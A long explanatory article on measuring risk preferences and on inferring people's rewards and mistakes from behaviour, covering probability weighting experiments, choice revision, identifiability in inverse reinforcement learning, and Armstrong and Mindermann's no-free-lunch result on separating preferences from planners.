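As in Oprea's experiment, careless answers could produce some of the main pattern. But random answers from a list that ran from $0 to $30 would average $15, so they can't explain why people were cautious on average in the middle row of the table, where the fair answer was also $15. The pattern also hardly changed when Farres and colleagues left out 95 participants who failed checks on the quality of their answers, and people's answers to repeated questions correlated at about 0.57. Carelessness is probably only part of the explanation. An imprecise sense of how the two chances compare, of the kind Khaw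 and colleagues proposed, could still explain much of the pattern.

No single model describes everyone. The upside potential model fitted half of the participants better than ordinary probability weighting did, and probability weighting was the better fit for 37%. Both models typically missed an individual's answers by more than $5, a large error when the top prize is $30.

### Two explanations that 24,000 answers can't separate

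The main pattern in the same experiment does not identify which model is correct. Two other models reproduce it, though neither allows the size of the chances to matter. In one, people value every dollar equally but weight the ratio of the two chances. In the other, they use true probabilities but have an S-shaped utility curve, convex for small prizes and concave for large ones.

Farres and colleagues prove that, with the formula they use for both curves, the two models are observationally equivalent. The easiest way to see why is to write everything as odds, meaning a fraction divided by one minus that fraction. Call the ratio of the chances *p* and the person's answer *m*. The weighting model says that

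odds of *m*/30 = *a* × (odds of *p*)^*b*.

In the S-shaped model, the odds of *p* equal a constant times the odds of *m*/30 raised to some power. Solving for *m*/30 gives the first equation again, with the constants renamed. Both models fit the full data best when *a* is about 0.67 and *b* about 0.46, and their predictions then match on all 189 questions.

Changing the prize would help tell the two models apart, but asking another 800 people the same questions wouldn't. Under both fitted models, a 10% chance of $30 is worth about $5.87. If the prize were $15, the chance would be worth half as much under the weighting model, about $2.93. Under the other model, it would be worth about $5.08, because $15 is still on the upper part of the S-shaped utility curve and has about 70% of the utility of $30. The experimenters used a $30 prize throughout, so they couldn't see this difference.

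### Letting people revise their choices

Suppose Ruth prefers $20 for certain to an 80% chance of $30, but prefers an 8% chance of $30 to a 10% chance of $20. The second pair is the first with an added 90% chance that she gets nothing whichever she picks, so the independence axiom requires her to choose the same way both times. She may care about certainty, or she may not have noticed how the pairs are connected. An experimenter can point out the connection and see whether she changes either choice.

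In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to report which rules, including the standard axioms, they wanted their choices to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries, and if they broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider both the rule and their choices. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them. In a 2019 draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck reported that a majority did so and concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes.

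Nielsen and Rehbeck included control rules alongside the axioms to check whether people would endorse any rule an experimenter showed them. They found that 60% of participants endorsed all six axioms, while 64.5% endorsed none of the control rules. Fewer than 1% endorsed everything. People who understood the experiment better were also more likely to endorse independence and less likely to endorse its control version. So most participants were not simply agreeing with everything they read, although more than a third accepted at least one control rule.

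This doesn't fully answer the related objection that the procedure itself may persuade people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the existing revision experiments all involve some "education" or "preaching". Getting Ruth to agree to a tidy rule and then showing her that she has broken it gives her a strong hint about what to do next. She may revise her choice because she sees that she made a mistake, or because she doesn't want to look inconsistent.

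*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) provides some evidence that people don't revise their choices just to please experimenters. In the study, 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Whenever a student's choices conflicted, the researchers broke the conflict down into steps simple enough for the student to see the problem. On average, the students' reconsidered choices were more consistent with all the axioms of expected utility except one related to regret. If the students had only wanted to please the experimenters, it is not clear why they would have made an exception for regret.

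A stricter test would give people the best arguments both for breaking the rule and for keeping it. Ruth might read that certainty lets her plan, and that losing a gamble with an 80% chance of winning would disappoint her, while losing one she expected to lose hardly would. The experimenter could then wait a month and offer her new gambles without mentioning any rule. If she followed independence in those too, it would be harder to attribute her revision to social pressure.

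*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to look for mistakes besides revision. The first is to test whether people misunderstand the options in specific ways, and the second is to ask how confident they are in their choices. The third is to check whether the same pattern appears in a setting where it is clearly wrong, as Oprea did with his riskless boxes. In experiments on risky choice, the three methods gave different answers about which choices people could improve. For example, Ruth might describe her ticket's odds and prize perfectly but have no idea whether it is worth $1 or $3 to her. The second method would flag her purchase as a possible mistake, but the first would not.

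If we ask Ruth why she buys the ticket, we can learn a lot about what she considers a good reason, which matters to anyone advising her. Her answer is weaker evidence of what causes the purchase, since people often explain their habits after the fact. If she says she buys it to daydream until Saturday, we can check her answer with the instant draw described earlier.

### Do the measurements carry over?

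If an experiment measures something stable about Ruth, the measurement should help us predict what she does elsewhere. Insurance is a demanding test because a model has to predict whether she will buy at a given price. In the experiment described earlier, by Johannes Jaspersen, Marc Ragin and Justin Sydnor, the 17 models predicted insurance choices badly. The measured attitudes did contain useful information about people's choices, but the predictions the models derived from them were wrong.

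The 2026 map suggests one reason. Researchers usually estimate weights by having people compare gambles with sure amounts, and those weights fail even when the same people compare two simple gambles for the same $30. We shouldn't expect them to work for insurance, where the outcomes are losses and people may think about the choice differently.

Some links with behaviour outside the laboratory are more encouraging. In a representative survey of Americans, Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg, Olivia Mitchell and Kim Peijnenburg found that people who overweighted small chances more strongly tended to have less diversified portfolios and were more likely to own lottery-like shares, which have a small chance of a very large gain. We would expect this if the weighting is real, because someone who spreads her money over hundreds of companies gives up most of her chance of getting rich from one of them.

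Dimmock and colleagues argue that this weighting is a preference, not a sign of poor numeracy. The link with lottery-like shares supports them, since poor numeracy would not obviously draw people to such shares in particular. But Lockwood and colleagues found a strong association between poor numeracy and lottery spending, so we can't assume the same conclusion holds for lottery tickets. Someone good with numbers can also have an imprecise sense of small chances, or believe without much evidence that he can pick the next successful company. To show that the weighting is a preference, we would need to know that investors still wanted these shares after seeing the odds and thinking them over.

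Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, suggest that earlier studies may have missed links between risk preferences and behaviour because they measured too few of those preferences. They paid 658 adolescents according to their choices in an experiment that measured two less familiar attitudes, prudence and temperance. Prudence is a preference for facing an unavoidable risk when one is better off rather than worse off. Temperance is a preference for keeping two risks apart. Both were strongly related to the adolescents' health, addictive and financial behaviour. Leaving them out could distort estimates of how risk aversion relates to behaviour.

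The size of the stakes limits what experiments can establish, particularly about insurance. Researchers can offer large gains where incomes are low, as Kachelmeier and Shehata did in Beijing, but they can't take $5,000 from a participant who loses a gamble. Most either impose small losses, often from money they have just given the participant, or ask about hypothetical large losses. Someone who has just received $20 may not mind losing part of it, and someone imagining a house fire may accept more risk than she would with a real house. For now, an insurer could use these measurements to guess which of two customers is more likely to want cover, but not how much either would pay for it.

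## Why can many reward functions produce the same behaviour?

Ruth soon finds out whether her insurance or lottery tickets pay out, but other choices matter mainly for what they make possible later. When Sam puts $1,000 in the bank, all he gets at the time is the chance to pay for a $2,000 trip next month. Someone who sees only his deposits can't tell whether he wants the trip or just likes having money in the bank.

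This new source of ambiguity remains even if an observer knows exactly how a person turns wants into actions and can watch her for as long as he likes.

### Choices with a future

Economists and AI researchers describe such problems with the same five ingredients:

- A state is the person's situation. Sam's account either is empty or holds $1,000.
- An action is something he can do in that state, such as spending this month's money or saving it.
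- Transitions give the probability of each next state. If the bank is safe, saving always leads to the state with $1,000.
- The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), is what action *a* is worth to him straight away in state *s*.
- The discount factor, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each period he has to wait. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 next period counts as 9 now.

The long-run value of an action adds what comes later to the immediate reward:

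*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × (expected value of the next state).

If people always took the best action, we would learn which action was best but not by how much. Much of the research therefore assumes that people take better actions more often, according to the softmax rule:

probability of *a* in *s* = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) ÷ (sum of exp(*Q*) over all actions in *s*).

A person choosing between two actions, L and R, picks L half the time if the actions are equally good, 73% of the time if L is better by 1, and 88% of the time if L is better by 2.

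We can work backwards from choices to values. The natural logarithm of 73% ÷ 27% is about 1, so someone who picks L 73% of the time must value it about 1 more than R in the long run. But the values could be 1 and 0, or 101 and 100, because adding the same number to both doesn't change her choices.

The unit of reward is arbitrary, as it is for utility. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that we can't separate the size of the rewards from the amount of randomness by observing choices. Doubling both would leave behaviour unchanged.

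In a one-off choice, actions differ in long-run value only by their rewards, but in a sequence the difference also includes everything that each action leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much information is missing. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, there are *nk* rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour provides only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* numbers, one for each state, that we could set to anything.

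### Rewards that cancel out

Let *h* be any function that gives each state a number, and change every reward to

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × (expected *h* of the next state) − *h*(*s*).

This is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. To see why it leaves behaviour alone, follow someone through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and add up the changes to her rewards:

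1. In the first period, she gains *γh*(*s*₁) and loses *h*(*s*₀).
2. In the second, after discounting, she gains *γ*²*h*(*s*₂) and loses *γh*(*s*₁).
3. In the third, she gains *γ*³*h*(*s*₃) and loses *γ*²*h*(*s*₂).

Each gain cancels the next period's loss, so over an endless future only the loss of *h*(*s*₀) remains. She is already in *s*₀ when she chooses, so this loss is the same for every action and her behaviour doesn't change. Cao and colleagues prove that, under the softmax rule, no other change to the rewards would preserve her behaviour in that environment.

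If *h* is the same in every state, all the rewards shift by the same amount, which only moves the zero of the scale. Otherwise, the new rewards can imply that she wants very different things.

Suppose Ruth starts in state S and has a discount factor of 0.9. Action L gives a reward of 1 and leads to A. Action R gives a reward of 0 and leads to B. A and B each give a reward of 0 every period forever. Let *h*(B) = 10 and *h* = 0 everywhere else.

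| | True reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| L in S | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 |
| R in S | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Each period in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Each period in B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |

Ruth still picks L 73% of the time under the new rewards, even though they seem to describe someone who loves R and then hates being in B. Choosing R gives her 9 immediately, but she then loses 1 every period forever. Those losses are as bad as losing 10 at once in B, or 9 when valued from S, one period earlier. R is therefore worth 9 − 9 = 0 in the long run and L is worth 1, as before, so L is still best.

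Suppose R is now rerouted to lead to A. Under the true rewards, L is worth 1 and R is worth 0, so Ruth still prefers L. Under the new rewards, R is worth 9 because it no longer leads to the offsetting loss in B, so she should pick R more than 99.9% of the time. An observer using the new rewards could therefore explain all her earlier choices perfectly and still mispredict her next one.

The 9 made sense only because R led to B, so it is a mistake to attach it to R itself. Ng and colleagues attached their bonuses to moves between particular states. Such a bonus would disappear if R stopped leading to B, and it wouldn't change which policy is best in any environment. But an observer who has only seen R lead to B can't tell whether the 9 belongs to the action or to the destination.

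Sam's savings have the same problem. As before, a month of ordinary spending is worth 1,000 to him and the trip 4,000, while saving is worth nothing at the time. Setting *h* to 2,000 for the state with savings makes saving worth 1,800 and the trip only 2,000. He still saves one month and travels the next. But if a thief began to empty his account every month, Sam would stop saving under the original rewards and continue under the new ones, because each deposit would still be worth 1,800 to him and ordinary spending only 1,000.

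Behaviour can even be explained without considering the future. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Ruth, that gives −0.31 for L, −1.31 for R and 0 for staying in A or B. These rewards reproduce her choices exactly, even if she never looks ahead.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error in an estimated reward can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but its error measure gives no weight to changes in the reward that don't affect behaviour.

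### Knowing one reward in each state

The usual remedy in economics is to assume that we know the reward for one action in every state. Suppose we know that R pays 0 and that each period in A or B pays 0. We can then work out what L pays:

1. A and B pay 0 forever, so being in either is worth 0.
2. R pays 0 and leads to B, so its long-run value is 0.
3. Ruth picks L 73% of the time, so its long-run value is 1.
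4. L leads to A, which is worth 0, so L must pay the whole 1 straight away.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the general proof, which is due to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. When the states lead to one another, step 1 becomes a set of simultaneous equations with only one solution.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is also enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. For example, we could assume that the average reward is 0.5 if Ruth picks L and R equally often.

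Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't rule out any behaviour. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are right, but the second matters more if we want to predict what happens after a change. Suppose an economist correctly assumes that L pays 1 and A pays 0, but wrongly assumes that each period in B costs 1. She will conclude that R pays 9. Her model will fit Ruth's choices perfectly at first, but it will stop fitting them if somebody reroutes R.

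Some assumptions of this kind are easier to believe than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction in which Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang assumed that a reader who quits a story gets nothing more from it, good or bad. That seems reasonable, but it is much harder to name an action we know is worth exactly nothing to Ruth, since she might enjoy skipping the lottery or worry after declining an insurance policy.

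### Restricting the form of the reward

Another remedy is to limit what the reward can depend on, for example by assuming that it depends on the state and not on the action. L and R must then give the same reward, so Ruth can prefer L only because A is better than B. Each period in A must be worth about 0.11 more than each period in B, since an extra 0.11 a period forever is worth 1.11 on arrival, or 1 when discounted back to S.

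This gives a unique answer about A and B, but the answer is wrong because Ruth likes L itself. If R also led to A, the restricted model would predict that she picks each action half the time, but she would pick L 73% of the time.

The restriction also doesn't let us work out what being in S is worth, because Ruth never chooses between S and another state. Cao and colleagues prove that this is the general obstacle when each action has only one possible result. Call two states linked if a person can reach either from the same starting point. We can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant, exactly when a chain of these links connects all the states.

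Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method, relies on this kind of restriction. It trains one system to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitation, and splits that system's score into a reward and a shaping term. In a test described by Rawat and Rust, experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained only to imitate failed completely, while one trained on the reward from adversarial IRL learned a new way to crawl. But Kang shows that the split is guaranteed to find the true reward only if that reward depends on the state alone, each action always has the same result in a given state, the states connect in the right way and the training reaches an exact optimum.

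We can also choose the simplest reward that fits the behaviour. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that may change over time, and look for the one that changes least often or needs the fewest features. They give a fast algorithm that always finds a reward with the fewest changes. Choosing this reward is sensible if we have reason to think that a person's aims are stable. Otherwise, we are choosing an explanation only because it is simple, and Ruth's aims may be more complicated.

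### Watching the same person somewhere else

The most convincing remedy is to change the environment and see what the person does. Suppose R now leads to A, as L does. Both actions then have the same future, so any preference between them must come from their immediate rewards. Ruth still picks L 73% of the time, so L's immediate reward must be 1 higher than R's. In the original environment, L was also better by 1 in the long run, so A and B must be equally good. This rules out the reward functions that give 9 for R and −1 for B.

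We could still add the same number to the rewards for L and R without changing Ruth's choices, because she leaves S after one choice and never returns. To rule this out, we need a third environment in which L brings her back to S and R leads to A. With the true rewards, she would almost always pick L, collecting 1 each time. If the rewards for L and R were both 5 lower, she would pick L only about 3% of the time, since it would be better to lose 5 once and leave. Her choices in all three environments determine every reward, up to a constant added to all of them.

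In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate the ambiguity that more experiments can remove from the harmless choice of zero and unit. They assume that the person always takes the best action, that her rewards depend only on the state, and that the researcher can arrange the transitions in any way. Under these assumptions, they prove that a small number of environments, which grows only logarithmically, is enough to remove the first kind of ambiguity.

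The earlier questions about gambles help explain why so few are needed. Suppose the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1. We can offer Ruth a choice between staying in some other state forever and a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state forever and a 50% chance of the worst state forever. If she prefers the gamble, the other state has a reward below 0.5, and we can ask again with a 25% chance of the best state. Each answer halves the range of possible rewards, so seven answers locate the reward to within 0.01.

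Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough under the softmax rule, if their transitions differ in the right way. Ruth's case needs three because she makes no choices in A or B for us to learn from. Observing two people with the same rewards but different discount factors can serve the same purpose. For an impatient person with a discount factor of 0.5, losing 1 every period in B would count as a loss of only 1 from S. R would then be worth 8 to her under the false rewards, and she would choose it, but under the true rewards she would still prefer L.

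The environments have to differ enough for the difference to show up in real data. If R led to A only 1% of the time, Ruth would pick L 73.1% of the time under the true rewards and 71.3% under the false ones. We would need over 2,000 choices to tell the two apart reliably. Her rewards also have to stay the same across environments, which is a strong assumption about people. If Sam moves to a town with a better bank, he may want different things there.

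Much of the early work on IRL didn't try to solve this problem. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most studies used one fixed environment, and that even studies with several environments aimed to copy behaviour in those environments rather than predict it in new ones.

Other people can be part of the environment too. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider rangers who want to predict where poachers will go. If the rangers always patrol the same way, two accounts of what the poachers want can fit the poachers' behaviour equally well but imply different responses to a new patrol. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from a single fixed strategy is enough to choose a good new one. They also give a method for choosing informative strategies. With this method, the loss from misjudging the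 other side shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

### Two fields with the same model

Economists' version of this research is called dynamic discrete choice, and it developed separately from IRL. The two fields explain random choices differently. In the model that John Rust used in 1987 to study when a bus company replaced its engines, a person always takes the best action, but some of her reasons are temporary ones that the economist can't see. If Ruth picks R 27% of the time, R was better for her on those occasions. In the most common version of IRL, she gets an additional reward for being unpredictable.

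Kang proves that, with a standard distribution for the unseen reasons and a matching reward for randomness, each action has the same long-run value and probability in both models, so no record of states and actions can show which model is right. An earlier form of IRL used a similar choice rule but treated picking R as an error. The difference matters because an adviser should leave Ruth's 27% alone if she has good reasons for it, but try to reduce it if she is making mistakes.

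The methods are also related. Economists usually look for the reward that makes the observed choices most likely, while a common approach in IRL looks for the reward under which the expert performs closest to the best possible policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that both methods give the same answer with unlimited data, as long as they allow the same rewards and both include the reward for randomness.

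Economists mostly estimate rewards to predict the effects of new policies. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car buyers' behaviour under very high taxes on new cars to estimate their preferences, then predicted what would happen if the government cut those taxes and taxed petrol more. AI researchers mostly estimate rewards to make a machine do a task well. Google Maps researchers used 110 million trips to learn which routes people prefer, and improved the quality of the app's routes by 16% to 24%.

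A route planner that works on the same roads as the drivers it learned from may do well even if its reward isn't the true one. A forecast about a new tax can go wrong if it relies on the wrong reward, although some forecasts are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. This difference helps explain why economists have worried more about ambiguity.

Both fields also usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what their actions lead to match the real probabilities. The study of insurance deductibles, for example, assumed that each household knew its chance of a claim. Rawat and Rust point out that newer IRL methods, which learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating their probabilities, still rely on this assumption.

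When we already know the reward, we can infer beliefs instead. Rust and three colleagues studied professional tennis players, assuming that a server wants only to win the game. They used the directions of the players' serves to infer what the players must have believed about their chances, and argued that these beliefs were distorted. We can't do this with Ruth's lottery tickets, because we don't know in advance whether she wants anything from them besides the money.

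All these ways of recovering a reward assume that the learner knows the planner, which includes the rule by which Ruth picks actions, her discount factor and her beliefs about where each action leads. If the learner is wrong about any of these, it can infer the wrong rewards even when the reward it already knows is correct. Suppose we know that L gives a reward of 1, A gives 0 and each period in B gives −1. From the same 73%, we would infer that R gives a reward of 9 if we assume Ruth's discount factor is 0.9, but only 1 if we assume it is 0.5.

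Inferring the planner as well as the reward is harder still. Rawat and Rust observe that people can't be perfect optimisers, since the program AlphaZero beats all of them at chess. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly, or on whether these people make mistakes because they can't work out the best action or because they have false beliefs about what their actions will do.

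## Can a learner infer a person's preferences and mistakes together?

Suppose a machine has watched Ruth long enough to predict what she would do in every possible situation. If it is also given the rule she chooses by, such as softmax, it can usually work out her rewards. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if she could be choosing by any rule at all, the machine cannot infer anything about what she wants.

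### Any reward fits any behaviour

A planner and a reward function together explain Ruth's behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the two fit. The proof takes two lines:

1. Choose any reward function, such as one that gives Ruth a point whenever her house burns down.
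2. Define a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns Ruth's actual policy. Given the reward for fires, it returns exactly what she does.

Watching Ruth in new environments doesn't help separate her preferences from her mistakes if the planner, the rule that turns her preferences into actions, is unrestricted. Such a planner can be a list of what she does in each environment, which is compatible with any reward. Changing where an action leads can expose a false reward created by potential-based shaping, but only because the observer already knows how Ruth would respond to each reward.

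The machine can't protect Ruth by being cautious either. Suppose it has to decide whether to buy her a ticket, and its only information is that each option has a reward between −1 and 1. The worst possible mistake would leave her with 2 less than the better option. If one option is worth 1 and the other −1, tossing a coin still loses her 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a general result of this kind from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the machine does, some reward function fits everything Ruth has done and makes the machine's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

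### Three explanations that fit perfectly

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd explanations that are also short, so a learner can't rely on choosing the simplest explanation to avoid absurd ones. The theorem would matter much less if the planners it relies on were all long and contrived. This is how the three explanations apply to Ruth.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a machine should do for her |
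|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Nothing. Every action has a reward of 0. | She does what she always does, whatever the rewards are. | Anything, since she doesn't care |
| Each purchase for itself | Insuring and buying the ticket have a reward of 1. Declining either has a reward of 0. | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward. | Exactly what she would have done |
| Perversity | Insuring and buying the ticket have a reward of −1. Declining either has a reward of 0. | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. | Cancel the policy and stop buying tickets |

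All three explanations predict everything she will ever do, so no observation of her behaviour can favour one over another. The second is an extreme version of the enjoyment model. It rewards her equally for whatever she does in any situation, which implies that she has never made a mistake.

Sensible explanations of a person's choices also have perverse counterparts that fit those choices equally well. Suppose Ruth wants money and gives small chances extra weight. Someone who wants to lose money, gives small chances the same extra weight, and always picks the option she likes least would buy the same insurance policy and lottery ticket.

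### Why simplicity doesn't rule them out

One way to measure the simplicity of an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Some made-up numbers show why this measure doesn't exclude the habit explanation:

1. The shortest program that reproduces all of Ruth's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long.
2. Any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour can also reproduce it. The program only needs one more instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. If that takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits.
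3. The habit explanation consists of the program for her behaviour, an instruction to ignore the reward function, and a reward of 0 for everything. If the additions take 100 bits, it is at most 1,000,100 bits long.
4. Even the shortest explanation of all is therefore at most 200 bits shorter than habit.

The other two explanations need only slightly different additions. Negating both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation about as short as the original, since it only adds a minus sign to each.

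Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the habit explanation, which runs about as fast as the program for Ruth's behaviour. Counting only the length of the reward function favours habit, which has the shortest one possible. If we counted only the planner, the other two explanations would do very well. If we required the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, we could still say that Ruth insures out of habit and buys tickets for their own sake, and divide the rest of her behaviour between the two explanations until the lengths matched.

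### What the argument leaves open

The first theorem is secure, but the result about simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Ruth's behavior is a single character and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that steps like applying a planner to a reward function take only a short program. Ordinary languages meet this condition, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

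The proof also doesn't show that a learner who prefers short programs would choose an absurd explanation. A common way to apply this preference is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the sensible explanation and habit differed by 200 bits, such a learner would practically rule out whichever was longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably longer than the shortest ones. They give three arguments:

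- A sensible explanation has to describe people's biases in great detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An account of Ruth's planner would have to say how strong this effect is for her, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- People disagree about what is rational. Their judgements differ between cultures and between individuals, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. Choosing one sensible explanation therefore seems to take information that isn't in Ruth's behaviour.
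- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for separating wants from errors for a very long time, and have not found one.

The first argument is weaker than it looks. Ruth's behaviour already includes the effects of all her biases, so any program that reproduces her behaviour must describe those biases too. If her brain contains something like a reward function and something like a planner, the shortest program might be the one that describes those two parts. The arguments may also prove too much. We could describe the history of the universe as laws acting on starting conditions or as a single "law" that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of physics.

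The second argument is better. Suppose the shortest program for Ruth has a part that makes a 0.1% chance feel like 1.4%. If we found this part, we would learn how she comes to buy the ticket, but not whether the part is a mistake in her planner or a preference a helper should respect, because the program can predict her perfectly without labeling its parts.

The perverse twin is also hard to dismiss on simplicity alone. If the two minus signs take four extra bits, a learner who halves the probability for each bit gives the twin a sixteenth of the original's probability. Nothing Ruth does can change that ratio, and in a language built around penalties instead of rewards, the twin could be the more likely of the two.

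### Limiting the mistakes she can make

The theorem no longer applies if we assume that people make only certain kinds of mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed three departures from perfect choice: random error, false beliefs and a kind of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. In one version, a reward *d* days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + *d*. Someone who discounts this way would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as only $55. But she would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, since these count as $3.44 and $3.23.

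One model infers a person's preferences and mistakes from the route she takes through a small town to find lunch. In one case, she heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so a simple preference for doughnuts doesn't explain her route. The model infers that either her choices are very random, or she prefers the café but failed to foresee the temptation. In another case, she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, which suggests that she foresaw the temptation.

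The model gave a 59% probability that a person preferred the café after she ate doughnuts on two trips and took the longer route to the café on a third. A model that did not account for impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as random. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was seven percentage points, so this was not a clear majority. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations of a single trip, and the three most common kinds were also the three the model rated highest.

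This shows that the model interprets simple stories roughly as people do, but not that either interpretation is right, because the walker was fictional and Evans and colleagues had no real preferences to check. If Ruth took a longer way home that avoided the shop that sells lottery tickets, the same reasoning would suggest that she doesn't really want to buy them. But she might just like the walk, and the model can infer only the reasons its designers included.

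Economists can sometimes prove that a restriction is enough to separate preferences from mistakes. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, gives axioms for the choices of someone who makes errors. If her choices satisfy them, she has a true utility function and a tendency to choose each option, and we can identify both from her choices. But the result assumes that her true preferences follow expected utility. If Ruth knowingly gives small chances extra weight, then under this approach, we can't count the extra weight as something she wants.

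### Starting where the aim is obvious

Another approach is to study people's mistakes in situations where we already know what they want. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, illustrate this with a coin that has just landed heads three times:

1. A woman can choose $120 if the next toss is heads and $90 if it is tails, or $85 for heads and $120 for tails. She chooses the second bet, which is worth $2.50 less on average.
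2. Before any tosses, she prefers the more valuable bets. We can safely assume that she doesn't value money more after tails than after heads, so she must think that tails is due.
3. After another three heads, she can choose four apples for heads and four oranges for tails, or five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She takes the first option and gives up a piece of fruit.
4. She expects tails, so she must prefer oranges to apples.

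We can infer what she likes from her choice of fruit once we know about her false belief. If we assumed that she knew the true odds, the choice would make no sense.

We could use the same idea to find out what Ruth believes about her ticket. Suppose she must choose between winning $1,000 if the ticket wins and winning $1,000 if she draws a red ball from a bag in which 0.15% of the balls are red. The prize is the same, so the shape of her utility curve doesn't matter. As long as she weights equal chances equally, she should choose the bag if she thinks the ticket has a 0.1% chance of winning, and the ticket if she thinks it has a 0.21% chance. The test fails if she enjoys the ticket itself.

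In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to automate this approach. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids where a few squares carried rewards. Some were impatient, short-sighted or wrong about their chances of slipping, and half also chose with some randomness. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned, and the researchers then worked backwards through it to infer the rewards.

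One version was first trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards. Another, without known rewards, started with a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 demonstrators.

| What the learner assumed | Share of the possible reward |
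|---|---|
| The demonstrator always takes the best action | 67% |
| The demonstrator takes better actions more often | 80% |
| Some rewards are known | 90% |
| The demonstrator is close to perfect | 85% to 86% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-perfection | −4% to 3% |

The last row shows the theorem in practice: without a starting assumption, the learner inferred rewards that were almost useless. Yet one of these versions predicted what the demonstrators would do when the walls moved better than any other version did. For the perfect demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 62% for the version that had seen known rewards. A learner can therefore predict what someone will do in a changed setting and still be badly wrong about what they want.

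Learning the planner also had a drawback. When the demonstrator was perfect, the neural networks recovered less than 90% of the possible reward, while an exact planning program recovered 98%. The exact program also did well with most of the biased demonstrators whose choices weren't random, although it wrongly assumed that they were close to perfect. But it recovered only 9% with two of the demonstrators whose choices were partly random. So in 2019, making a slightly wrong assumption about the planner often worked better than trying to learn it, but sometimes failed badly.

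Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) have since much reduced this drawback in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They skip the planner and train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which both are known. On the grids that Shah and colleagues designed, the system recovered nearly all the possible reward from every kind of demonstrator.

The system also worked with simulated robot arms that did the task badly or not at all. In one test, the demonstrations showed an arm reaching towards the place where an object should go, without ever picking the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. The system could even learn from arms that consistently reached for the opposite of the right place,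 because it had already seen enough arms with the same habit whose aims were known.

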